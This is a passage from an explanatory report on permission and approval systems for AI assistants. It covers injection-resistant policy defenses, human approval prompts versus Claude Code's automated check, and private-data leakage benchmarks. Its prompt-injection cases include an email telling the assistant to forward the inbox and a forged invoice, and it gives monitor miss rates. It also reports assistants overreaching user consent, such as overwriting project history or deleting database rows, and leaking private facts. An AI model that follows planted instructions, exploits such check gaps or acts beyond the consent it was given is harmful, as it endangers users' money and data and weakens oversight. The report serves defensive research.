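2. The list turns out to ask for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account (a workplace chat service). The model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack.
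3. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the two policies. If every call allowed by the new policy was also allowed by the old one, the change takes effect automatically. This one allows more, so it needs approval.
4. Once the assistant has found the user's Slack name, the model limits posting to that name. This only narrows the policy, so it needs no approval.
5. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if it deceives the model into proposing a right to send email, the solver detects the expansion and holds it for approval.

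Progent's main test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that, in *Progent*'s revised evaluation, the assistant completed slightly fewer tasks with Progent when nobody attacked, 76.3% compared with 79.4% without it. Under attack, it completed more tasks with Progent, 61.3% compared with 54.0%.

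The researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% figure does not come from the approval step. The first policy alone had cut successful attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so a user would not face many approval requests.

Later tests of Progent are less favourable. In *AgentCap*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) ran it on a newer version of AgentDojo, where it completed 68% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 78% for their own system. They explain that Progent's policies often allowed only the values that the model had anticipated, which blocked legitimate calls. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) identifies a separate weakness in long conversations, where some products replace earlier messages with a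 summary to save space. When Progent wrote its policy from such a summary instead of the user's request, 31 of 100 planted attacks succeeded, about the same as the 33 that succeeded with no defence. Keeping the first policy for the whole conversation isn't a good alternative, because the assistant then finished the second of two tasks in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 when Progent wrote a new policy for each request.

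AgentCap returns to policies written by people and combines them with short-lived permissions of the kind Hardy recommended. In its banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers a single call. A policy can also forbid an assistant from holding two permissions at once, such as access to customer records and the right to send messages outside the company. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo fell from 33% to zero, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell by 7 percentage points. But the researchers wrote the policies after reading descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, which a company can't do for requests its employees haven't made yet.

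Google's *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a direct successor to Conseca, also has a model write the policy from the request, but adds rules that depend on what the assistant has already done. If the user asks for a refund to "the person who sent me money last week", the policy can require the assistant to read the transactions first, then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount that appear in them. A plain list of permitted tools would let the assistant pay any amount to anyone.

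In a harsher security test, the team also assumed that an attacker already controlled the assistant completely and checked whether the policy left any way to reach the attacker's goal. Sapien blocked 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, against 83–87% for a list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and attacks that use the same tools as the task, it blocked 62–85%, roughly twice as many as the list. These results can't be compared directly with Progent's 1.0%, which also reflects attacks that the model ignored on its own.

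Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an assistant without a policy, depending on the model. Some failures came from trivial mismatches, such as when the policy specified "London Luxury Hotel" and the database contained "London Luxury". The delay may bother users more than the failed tasks. An average AgentDojo task took 66–144 seconds with Sapien and 12–62 seconds without it, mostly because the model had to write the policy.

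More than 80% of the attacks that got past Sapien depended on the meaning of text, usually text the assistant wrote. For example, one attacker tried to change a candidate's rejection to "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. The policy has to let the assistant write the summary, and fixed rules about tools and file names don't establish whether it is true.

Sapien often leaves read actions unrestricted so that the assistant can explore, and Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive read tools for every task in their AgentDojo test. These systems therefore do more to stop an assistant from sending or paying than from reading data it doesn't need.

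Vague requests remain a problem for all of them. Tiffany and colleagues give the examples of "handle my inbox", which permits almost anything, and "reply to Bob" when the inbox has messages from two Bobs. If a company has two outside lawyers, a policy written from "send the contract to our outside lawyer" may allow the assistant to send it to either. Sapien's developers suggest that a future version could detect the ambiguity and ask the user which one they meant before writing the policy.

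## Approval by people and by automated checks

Fixed rules leave many actions undecided. A company can restrict an assistant to approved email domains, but that rule doesn't determine whether the assistant should send a particular contract to a particular lawyer today. For such decisions, a product can ask the user with an approval prompt or use an automated check, usually a second model that allows or blocks the action. Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, relied on prompts by default until August 2026. Anthropic has since moved it and most other Claude apps towards the automated check, after its data suggested that people approve almost everything.

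### What a prompt should show

A user can judge an action only if the prompt makes clear what will happen. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's approval card names the app and describes the proposed action. For the plumber's invoice, the card would show the bank, an amount of £240 and an account number. The user can check the amount against what they expected, but hardly anyone knows their plumber's account number. A better prompt would add that the number came from an email this morning and differs from the one the user paid last year. Only the assistant product could add this, since the bank never sees the email.

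The prompt should also tell the user whether they can undo the action, as recommended by *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. Sometimes the user needs to correct an action rather than refuse it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back so that a person can change the action's parameters, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). If the assistant has read £240 as £2,400, the user could correct the figure and let the payment go ahead.

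Many approval prompts give users little help in judging an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about assistants and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. In 80 reports, the user had switched to a mode that allows every action without asking. The paper argues that a stream of uninformative prompts drives people to allow everything.

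### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading prompts after approving many of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that prompts also give users a second job on top of their own task, because they must judge whether each step is accurate, safe and likely to have side effects. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user complains of having to confirm every change to a project list in Notion. The user approves all of these requests and would rather confirm only destructive changes.

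Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. In August Anthropic reported a figure of 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks.

These percentages are weaker evidence of carelessness than they look. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. A user may also reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. The rejections do suggest that people read plans, which arrive less often than prompts and describe the work in ordinary language.

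In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed. Asking for approval too often can therefore result in no review at all.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. In that model, a system that sends a person five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because each request makes the next approval more automatic. The result doesn't come from observing people, so it supports the reasoning, but designers can't use it to determine how many prompts are too many. Attackers could also exploit the effect. The Singapore Consensus cites work from Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks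 designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### The study with 1,053 testers

Approval rates don't show whether people notice a dangerous action, so Anthropic ran an experiment. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with what Claude Code's automated check decided on the same commands.

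| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Automated check | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |

The automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't fully explain the missed commands, since testers let through about five in six even at the start. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared much about a project that wasn't theirs.

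One of the study's main limits is that the testers had no files of their own at stake. A person about to lose a year's photographs might read more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product and published the result to support a change it was making. The actions were all coding commands, and someone who skims past a line of shell code might still stop at "pay £2,400 to an account you have never used" or "post this publicly". The gap is so wide that more motivated testers probably wouldn't have closed it, but the study didn't measure how people review payments or posts.

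### Ordinary users and everyday actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a requested ride to the airport, and seven went beyond them. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount.

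One group, which approved or denied every action, blocked about 60% of the excessive actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. Participants were strictest about a public post announcing that the user was travelling, which 21% approved. About a third approved $12 travel insurance, a $25 lounge pass, the permanent deletion of an old timesheet, and access to private messages or bank transactions. Most (88%) let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight.

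A second group had help from a model that allowed eight harmless actions itself and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven excessive ones. Participants blocked 54% of the excessive actions, which was no better than the first group. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make participants stricter, perhaps because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone.

The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were prompted about, and the group blocked only about 40% of excessive actions overall. Yan can't explain the higher approval rate, partly because this group's prompts covered only the categories each person had set to "ask". People in all three groups reported a high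 degree of control, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a permission design protects the user.

The 60% block rate looks far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. Readable prompts may be part of the reason, but the tests differ in too many other ways to be sure. Buying $12 insurance does little harm, and some participants may have thought it a good idea. They also had no real money or data at risk, a weakness of both studies.

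### How the automated check works

Claude Code's version, called auto mode, is unusually well documented. Anthropic's March account and its later documentation, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, describe the following sequence:

1. The product applies the user's fixed rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run.
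2. Most read actions, and edits to files in the user's working folder, go ahead without a check.
3. The product sends nearly everything else to the check. The check receives the user's messages, the standing instructions for the project and the assistant's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. It doesn't receive the assistant's explanations or the content that the assistant has read.
4. In the first stage, a model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass at this point and run.
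5. If the first stage objects, the model goes through the same material again and reasons about it before giving a final answer.
6. If the answer is still to block, the assistant gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product returns to approval prompts.

Anthropic withholds the assistant's explanations from the check because a persuasive one could lead to a bad decision. It also withholds web pages, files and emails because they might contain instructions from an attacker. When Anthropic included all this text, the check performed worse on the company's test of overreaching actions.

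The design makes it harder to check actions that depend on facts in the withheld text. With the forged invoice, the check would receive the user's request to pay the plumber and a payment call with an amount and an account number. It would not receive the email, so it couldn't compare the account number with an older invoice or detect a suspicious sender. Anthropic acknowledges that, in general, the check can't determine whether the assistant found a value in a search result or made it up.

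The automated check interprets the user's consent narrowly. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise the assistant to delete a batch of them. To approve a blocked action, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers only that action. The user cannot lift some blocks from within the conversation. The check also enforces restrictions the user states, so "wait until I review" blocks the next step until the user lifts the restriction. It finds these restrictions by rereading the conversation, and can lose one when the product summarises a long session. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

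### How often the check is wrong

In March Anthropic reported error rates on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overreached | Dangerous action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

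The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it lets through some dangerous actions the first stage stopped. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because frequent false alarms would interrupt users again.

The 17% is the more realistic of the two miss rates, because those actions came from real sessions in which an assistant had gone too far. It is also imprecise, since it amounts to about nine misses in 52, and by a standard calculation the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the instructions to fix the problem, but the drawbacks of every change outweighed the benefits.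 It concluded that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of critical systems.

Anthropic has strengthened the check since then. For instance, it worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a set of synthetic attacks, and the check's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7%. Tests against prompt injection are separate because their results also depend on how well the assistant itself resists.

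Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

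Users chose their own mode, however, and some switch to manual approval for riskier work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most tasks but verifies each call himself when working on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both methods worked equally well. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

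An outside test was much less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or acceptable risk was not. Auto mode missed most of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. Many never reached the check because the assistant edited a project file instead of running a command. But the check also missed most of the excessive actions it did review, and it blocked far more harmless ones than in Anthropic's data. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the harder workload and don't consider the results contradictory. However, ordinary users often make vague requests, so this workload may resemble theirs more than a programmer's routine commands do.

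### A worked example

Suppose that an organisation's assistants request 200,000 actions, of which 200 are dangerous. Anthropic's published rates give the following rough totals:

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| People, at the testers' 13.6% catch rate | about 173 | no published rate |
| Automated check, at 89% caught and 0.4% wrongly blocked | about 22 | about 800 |

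The 13.6% and 89% rates come from commands planted in the August study, while the 0.4% rate comes from the work of Anthropic's employees in March. At the March miss rate of 17%, the check would miss 34 dangerous actions instead of 22. If requests were as ambiguous as those in the outside test, it would miss most of the dangerous actions. The share of dangerous actions is invented.

About four in five of the check's blocks would be mistakes, because harmless actions are so much more common. This matters less if the assistant finds another approach, as it usually does in Claude Code. It would matter more if each block became a prompt, because the user would learn that the warnings are usually wrong. If people reviewed everything by hand instead, 200,000 prompts would take about 440 hours at the roughly eight seconds per decision that people took in Yan's simulation.

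### The new default

Auto mode became the default in Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and the Claude Code documentation now lists it as the default on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. Enterprise customers mostly still start in manual approval mode. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, administrators can prevent new tasks from starting in auto mode or remove the mode altogether.

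In auto mode, a connector tool marked "Needs approval" runs without asking the user unless an automated check flags the action, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, a guide to Claude's mode for longer tasks. A tool marked "Always allow" skips both the user and the check, unless its connector labels it as destructive. Users who want a prompt every time need a newer setting, "Always ask", which Anthropic was still rolling out in November. With that setting, the user's answer replaces the automated check for that tool, and Claude may still be able to get the same information through a different tool without asking.

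Anthropic's figures all concern Claude Code. The company says it used the findings to improve auto mode across its products, but this is weaker support than a test on mailboxes and payment accounts would be. Its guidance is more cautious than the default. When a task involves money, messages sent in the user's name or important files, Anthropic advises people to follow the work closely or consider returning to manual approval, but users who never open the help page won't see this.

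In ChatGPT, approval depends more on the type of action. Even if the user lets ChatGPT approve low-risk actions, higher-risk ones may require confirmation or be refused. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review include sending a message, making a purchase and sharing health or financial information. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and operates websites for the user. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that permission to visit a site doesn't cover payments or bookings there, which need separate confirmation. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes similar prompts before purchases and deletions. For desktop use, OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language guide to permissions, recommends asking for approval for most tasks, and users have to switch on automatic review themselves.

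ChatGPT's cloud browser should prompt the user before any payment, even one that looks correct, whereas Claude's auto mode could make a payment through a connector without a prompt if the check found that it matched the request. The difference is smaller in practice because Claude in Chrome refuses purchases altogether and some ChatGPT connectors offer "Allow all actions".

### Should people still confirm payments and posts?

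One argument against routine confirmation is that the testers approved most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh. If people review payments in the same way, a prompt adds delay and a false sense of safety. It may also shift the blame to a user who never had a realistic chance of spotting the problem. Confirmation also requires someone to be present, and an assistant that needs approval while its user is away can only wait or give up. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions, and some users leave it running overnight.

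But payments and posts are much rarer than coding commands. Someone who pays four bills a week through an assistant gets four prompts, far fewer than the 50 after which the testers had almost stopped catching anything. The user also has information that the automated check lacks, such as that the plumber never finished the job, or that the neighbour named in a draft post has just been bereaved. And the harm can be permanent, so asking the user is worth a few seconds' delay.

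Even satisfied customers of auto mode make exceptions for messages to other people. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set it not to approve Slack messages or emails. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so the exceptions they describe are more informative than their enthusiasm. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* also tells the university's users to keep manual approval for sending messages and making purchases.

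The case for asking users to confirm payments and posts is stronger than the case against, provided that the prompts are few and informative and the automated check still runs. In the August study, human review added almost nothing to the check, but the reviewers had nothing like a user's knowledge of the plumber or the neighbour. Whether that knowledge would help in practice is untested. A prompt showing only an account number would probably stop few forged invoices, because the user would have nothing to compare the number with.

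Products could also save confirmation for when the user's knowledge matters most. Yan suggests that after a user has approved the same recipient several times, a product might offer a rule that allows that recipient but still requires approval for new ones. For payments, the rule should also limit the amount. Otherwise, a misread amount of £2,400 would go to a familiar plumber without confirmation. Yan also proposes a short countdown before reversible actions to let the user cancel. The countdown would suit a calendar invitation better than a bank transfer, and it helps only if someone is watching the screen.

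## What access to private files and mail exposes

Approval prompts and automated checks mostly cover write actions, so reading is largely unsupervised. Yet a private fact the assistant has read can appear in any later reply, message or tool call.

An assistant can search every file its user has permission to open, including files the user has never looked at. Some of those files are open to the whole company because someone chose the wrong sharing option, and they have stayed private only because nobody knew they were there. An employee who asks an assistant about pay in their team might get an answer from a spreadsheet that the personnel department never meant to share.

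A search can also combine facts that reveal little separately. A pharmacy receipt, an insurer's letter and a weekly calendar entry with a doctor's surname could together identify an illness. File permissions don't address this, since they apply to one file at a time.

Access to mail also puts other accounts at risk, because many websites let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link or code, which an assistant that can read the mailbox can also read. If the assistant can also operate a browser, it may be able to take over the account, unless the site asks for a second proof of identity. Gmail's permission scopes can't exclude reset emails, but a company can exclude them by limiting which senders' mail ChatGPT may search.

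### Live retrieval and synced copies

Some connectors retrieve files live, so the file service checks the user's rights at each request. Others copy the text in advance and search the copy, called a synced index.

According to OpenAI, when an administrator sets up the synced version for a whole company, ChatGPT splits the files into passages and stores them in an encrypted index with a copy of their permissions. When an employee asks a question, ChatGPT returns only passages from files that the copied permissions let that employee open. It collects changes once an hour, including file deletions and withdrawn permissions.

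The permissions copied into ChatGPT's index can therefore be about an hour out of date. Suppose a manager shares a folder of redundancy plans with the whole company by mistake at 9:50, the index updates at 10:00, and the manager removes access at 10:05. Live retrieval would expose the folder for only those 15 minutes, but with the index, any employee's assistant could answer from it until the next update at 11:00. If people withdraw permissions at random times, the average delay is half an hour, and a failed update would make it longer.

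Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* calls this delay a "stale permissions window" and recommends live retrieval. But live retrieval also sends data to the assistant's vendor, and file names and locations can reveal sensitive information even if the text isn't sent. For example, a file called "Leeds office closure" suggests that the office is closing. OpenAI says an index gives better search, which is presumably why companies accept a second copy of their files.

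### Sensitivity labels and outside connectors

Companies often mark files with sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential". A label can trigger protections, including encryption and rules about which programs may process the file. On 18 May 2026 Microsoft tested whether these protections still worked when people used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to reach files in SharePoint, its file store for companies. It gave each assistant the same request to summarise a named file, and compared the results with those of its own assistant, Copilot.

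| Condition of the file | Copilot | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has no access | No access | No access | No access | No access |
| Sensitivity label, with a policy that blocks Copilot | Blocked | Read it | Read it | Read it |
| Label with encryption; user has access | Read it | Could not decrypt it | Could not decrypt it | Could not decrypt it |
| Encrypted, with extraction restricted; file open in Excel | Blocked | Summarised it | Not applicable | Summarised it |
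| Site limited to groups that exclude the user | No access | No access | No access | Summarised it from search metadata |

In the second row, the policy did not stop other products, which is unsurprising because the company had written it to block Copilot. The result still matters to an administrator who assumes that a label protects a file everywhere.

Encryption worked better, though not reliably. Claude could not decrypt the file in the third row, but it obtained a preview of the contents in a similar test with a blocking policy added. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference. In the fourth row, ChatGPT and Claude, working inside Excel, summarised a file the user had already opened, although its label restricted extracting its contents.

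The last row may point to a weakness on Microsoft's side as well. Claude's connector gets its data from Microsoft's interfaces, so they presumably supplied the metadata about a file the user could not open.

Microsoft compared competitors' products with one of its own, which the document recommends. Vendors have also since replaced the models used in the tests. The tests are useful as a list of cases a company can try on its own files before it switches on a connector.

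SharePoint has a setting that keeps a site's files out of search results without changing who may open them. In one test, all four assistants failed to find such a file unless the user had recently worked with it, which supports the concern about files nobody has noticed. The setting gives a company time to correct its permissions, but anyone with the link and permission can still open the file.

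### The people who see the answer

Even perfectly enforced file permissions control only who may open a file, not who sees what an assistant repeats from it. Suppose the head of personnel asks an assistant, in a chat channel with 30 members, how much money remains for a new analyst. The file service confirms that she may see the salary file, so the assistant opens it and replies that £52,000 remains after the two current analysts' salaries of £48,000 and £61,000. The other 29 members can now read both salaries, although nobody checked whether they were allowed to.

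*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a worse version, in which the assistant always uses the finance chief's credentials. A junior analyst asks about the pay budget, and everyone in the channel learns the chief executive's salary.

Kolhe's remedy is to work out who will see the answer before retrieving anything, and to give the assistant access only to what all of them may open:

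*files the assistant may use = files open to member 1 ∩ files open to member 2 ∩ … ∩ files open to member 30*

The salary file would then never enter the conversation. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells access-control software of this kind, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the product. However, one contractor in the channel could limit the assistant to the few files that contractor can open. The rule also doesn't cover people who join later and read old messages. A private reply to the head of personnel's question would be simpler.

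File permissions also don't cover facts that the user typed into the chat or that the assistant remembers. In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested models in group conversations and found that the models leaked substantially more private information than one-to-one tests suggest. In a group, an assistant should share a private detail only if it is suitable for every member, and the models had trouble keeping track of who was present. Existing defences helped only partly and made the assistants less useful.

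### Contextual integrity

Most tests of this problem draw on contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that a disclosure is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists the five things that describe a flow of information:

- the person it is about
- the sender
- the recipient
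- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which it passes, such as "in confidence"

A hospital may send a patient's diagnosis to the family doctor for treatment, but sending it to the patient's employer is improper, even though the diagnosis is equally sensitive in both cases. A list of secret words or files therefore can't determine whether an assistant should share something. *Say Something Else* (2026) adds that an assistant has to judge how much information is enough for the purpose. When declining a meeting, for example, "I can't make Tuesday morning" may be enough without naming the clinic.

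The theory doesn't specify the norms, and people disagree about them, so researchers usually test only the clearer cases or check their labels against human opinion.

### Tests of needless disclosure

AgentDAM (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025), an early test of assistants in action, gave them 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and GitLab. Each task came with a conversation or document that contained both useful and irrelevant private information. In one task, the assistant had to approve a colleague's code, and its comment also revealed that another colleague would soon be away.

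Models from the GPT-4 family leaked sensitive information the task didn't need in 25–46% of tasks, compared with about 10% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Telling the models what counted as sensitive, with worked examples, lowered every model's rate to between 6% and 18%, but they completed somewhat fewer tasks. Leaks were most common when the assistant had to write at length. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, compared with 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list.

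The paper also reports that models seem much more careful when asked whether a detail is fit to share than when carrying out a task. That comparison appears to contain an error, because its scores for models carrying out tasks are identical to their task-completion scores elsewhere in the paper. If the reported privacy scores are used instead, GPT-4o still does better when asked (92%) than when carrying out a task (64%), but both Llama models do worse when asked.

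Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, studied what models reveal over many tasks. They invented 10 people with an average of 147 personal facts each, and had models write messages on their behalf to doctors, landlords, employers and others. A person's high blood pressure, for example, belonged in a message to the doctor but not in one to a financial adviser. The main measure was the share of facts that a model revealed at least once where it should have withheld them.

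For GPT-5, the share was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. It reached 25.1% when the model wrote each message five times. Small risks add up because one message is enough to reveal a fact. If each message has an independent chance *p* of revealing it, the chance that at least one of *n* messages does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 1% risk per message becomes 33% over 40 messages. The 25.1% figure probably overstates the risk to a user who reads several drafts and sends one, but the 9.6% figure does not depend on repeated drafts.

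Models that withheld information more often wrote worse messages. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of improper disclosure in the five-draft test, at 14.8%, but it included only 44% of the facts that recipients needed. Training can reduce improper disclosure. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small model improperly revealed about 26% of facts after 48 tasks, and less than 5% after training on when to share.

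Private facts are harder to protect at work because they often sit in the same document as the facts an assistant needs. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave assistants office tasks in which they would find four essential and four sensitive items. Depending on the model, the assistant passed on at least one sensitive item in 16–51% of cases. Assistants leaked more when writing to a superior than to a subordinate, and generally less when writing outside the company. DeepSeek-R1, which leaked in the smallest share of cases, passed on only about half of the essential items.

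### Results on 2026 models

The models in those tests are now old. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, tested newer ones on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack, Calendar and PayPal. Each model ran inside a framework, the software that connects it to its tools. A task counted as a leak if any protected fact reached someone who should not have had it. The results included the following:

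| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Leaked on first run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

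These figures don't estimate how often assistants leak in ordinary use, because the team reworded the tasks to get an assistant to reveal too much, then kept only those on which another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. The comparison between products is more informative, although choosing tasks on which one model leaked may favor some of the others. Claude Opus 5 leaked 11 percentage points less in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, so the framework matters as well as the model. The models that leaked least completed nearly as many tasks as the rest, which suggests that an assistant can leak less without becoming much less useful.

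In one task, a recruiter's assistant running on GPT-6 Astra had to email a manager about the candidates for a job. The request told it to quote the source on anything that affected a candidate's standing. Although nobody had asked for it, the assistant included a background-check note about one applicant's minor criminal record from 2017, which the manager had no right to see. An employee in a hurry could easily word a request this way.

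The assistants were better at protecting data that looks secret. On average they leaked 17% of credit card details and 29% of US social security numbers, compared with 77% of booking details and 85% of personal preferences. A filter that searches for card numbers would therefore miss most of the leaked data.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested 265 scenarios in which several colleagues share one system. When a single assistant running on GPT-5.6 Sol gathered facts for a decision, it gathered only 0.2% of the private details unrelated to the task, but 36% of those attached to a fact it needed, such as the medical appointment that explains why someone is busy at ten. It also gathered 43% of the facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. These figures count everything the assistant gathered, whether or not it appeared in the final answer.

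Adding a filter to that assistant cut improper disclosures from about 25% to 6%, but the share of needed facts it gathered fell from 97% to 78%. Giving each colleague a separate assistant also reduced disclosures. When those assistants shared a memory, however, they sent each other fewer private facts but stored more of them where the wrong colleague's assistant could read them.

### What a connected app learns from a request

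An assistant can also disclose private information to the service it is using. Suppose a user asks for a hotel near an appointment, and their mailbox contains a letter from a cancer clinic. The booking site needs only a place and two dates. If the assistant searches for "quiet room near the oncology unit, for a patient after treatment", it might find a better hotel, but it would also reveal the illness to the site.

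OpenAI says that a connected app gets no general access to a user's memories and receives only what ChatGPT includes in each request. This limits how much data the app gets, but a request can still contain private information. OpenAI advises companies to treat anything they send to a custom connector as shared with an outside party.

Ordinary tool permissions don't help much here. They determine whether an assistant may use a tool, but not which facts it may put into the request, as Dong, Lu and colleagues point out in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026). The user may never see those facts if the product shows only a summary of the action. Dong and colleagues propose checking each value against its purpose and destination before the request goes out. Instructing the assistant to use only necessary data protects less, because the rest of the data stays within its reach, as *GapLeak* (2026) observes.

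### What stored memory adds

Many assistants have a memory that carries facts from one conversation into later ones. A user might mention a pregnancy in March while asking for diet advice. The assistant could still have that fact in memory when it writes to the user's landlord in June, even if the user has forgotten mentioning it. According to OpenAI, memory can also help ChatGPT decide whether to use an app and how to word its request to the app.

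People don't choose most of what goes into an assistant's memory. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) cites a finding that users had not initiated 96% of ChatGPT's memory entries. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT users' stored memories, found that 28% contained personal data as European law defines it and 52% contained psychological information.

Jarin and colleagues then tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026. They gave each one unusual details about two invented people and asked about them in later sessions. The memory that users could inspect showed about 20% less, on average, than the assistants had stored. Pasting in text that contained a word such as "remember" led some assistants to store more, even though the user only wanted help with the current task. After the researchers deleted everything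 they could, all five assistants revealed much less, but each still retained some details.

In a separate trial with Gemini, 31.9% of the stored details reached an outside recipient by email. The researchers present this as a proof of concept using text crafted to draw the details out, so it doesn't show how often Gemini would do this unprompted. A memory can also leak without appearing in the message. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tests whether an observer can infer from a routine piece of writing that the model had access to a particular memory, such as a pregnancy. Reading a draft before sending it would not reliably catch this kind of leak, because the draft might not mention the pregnancy.

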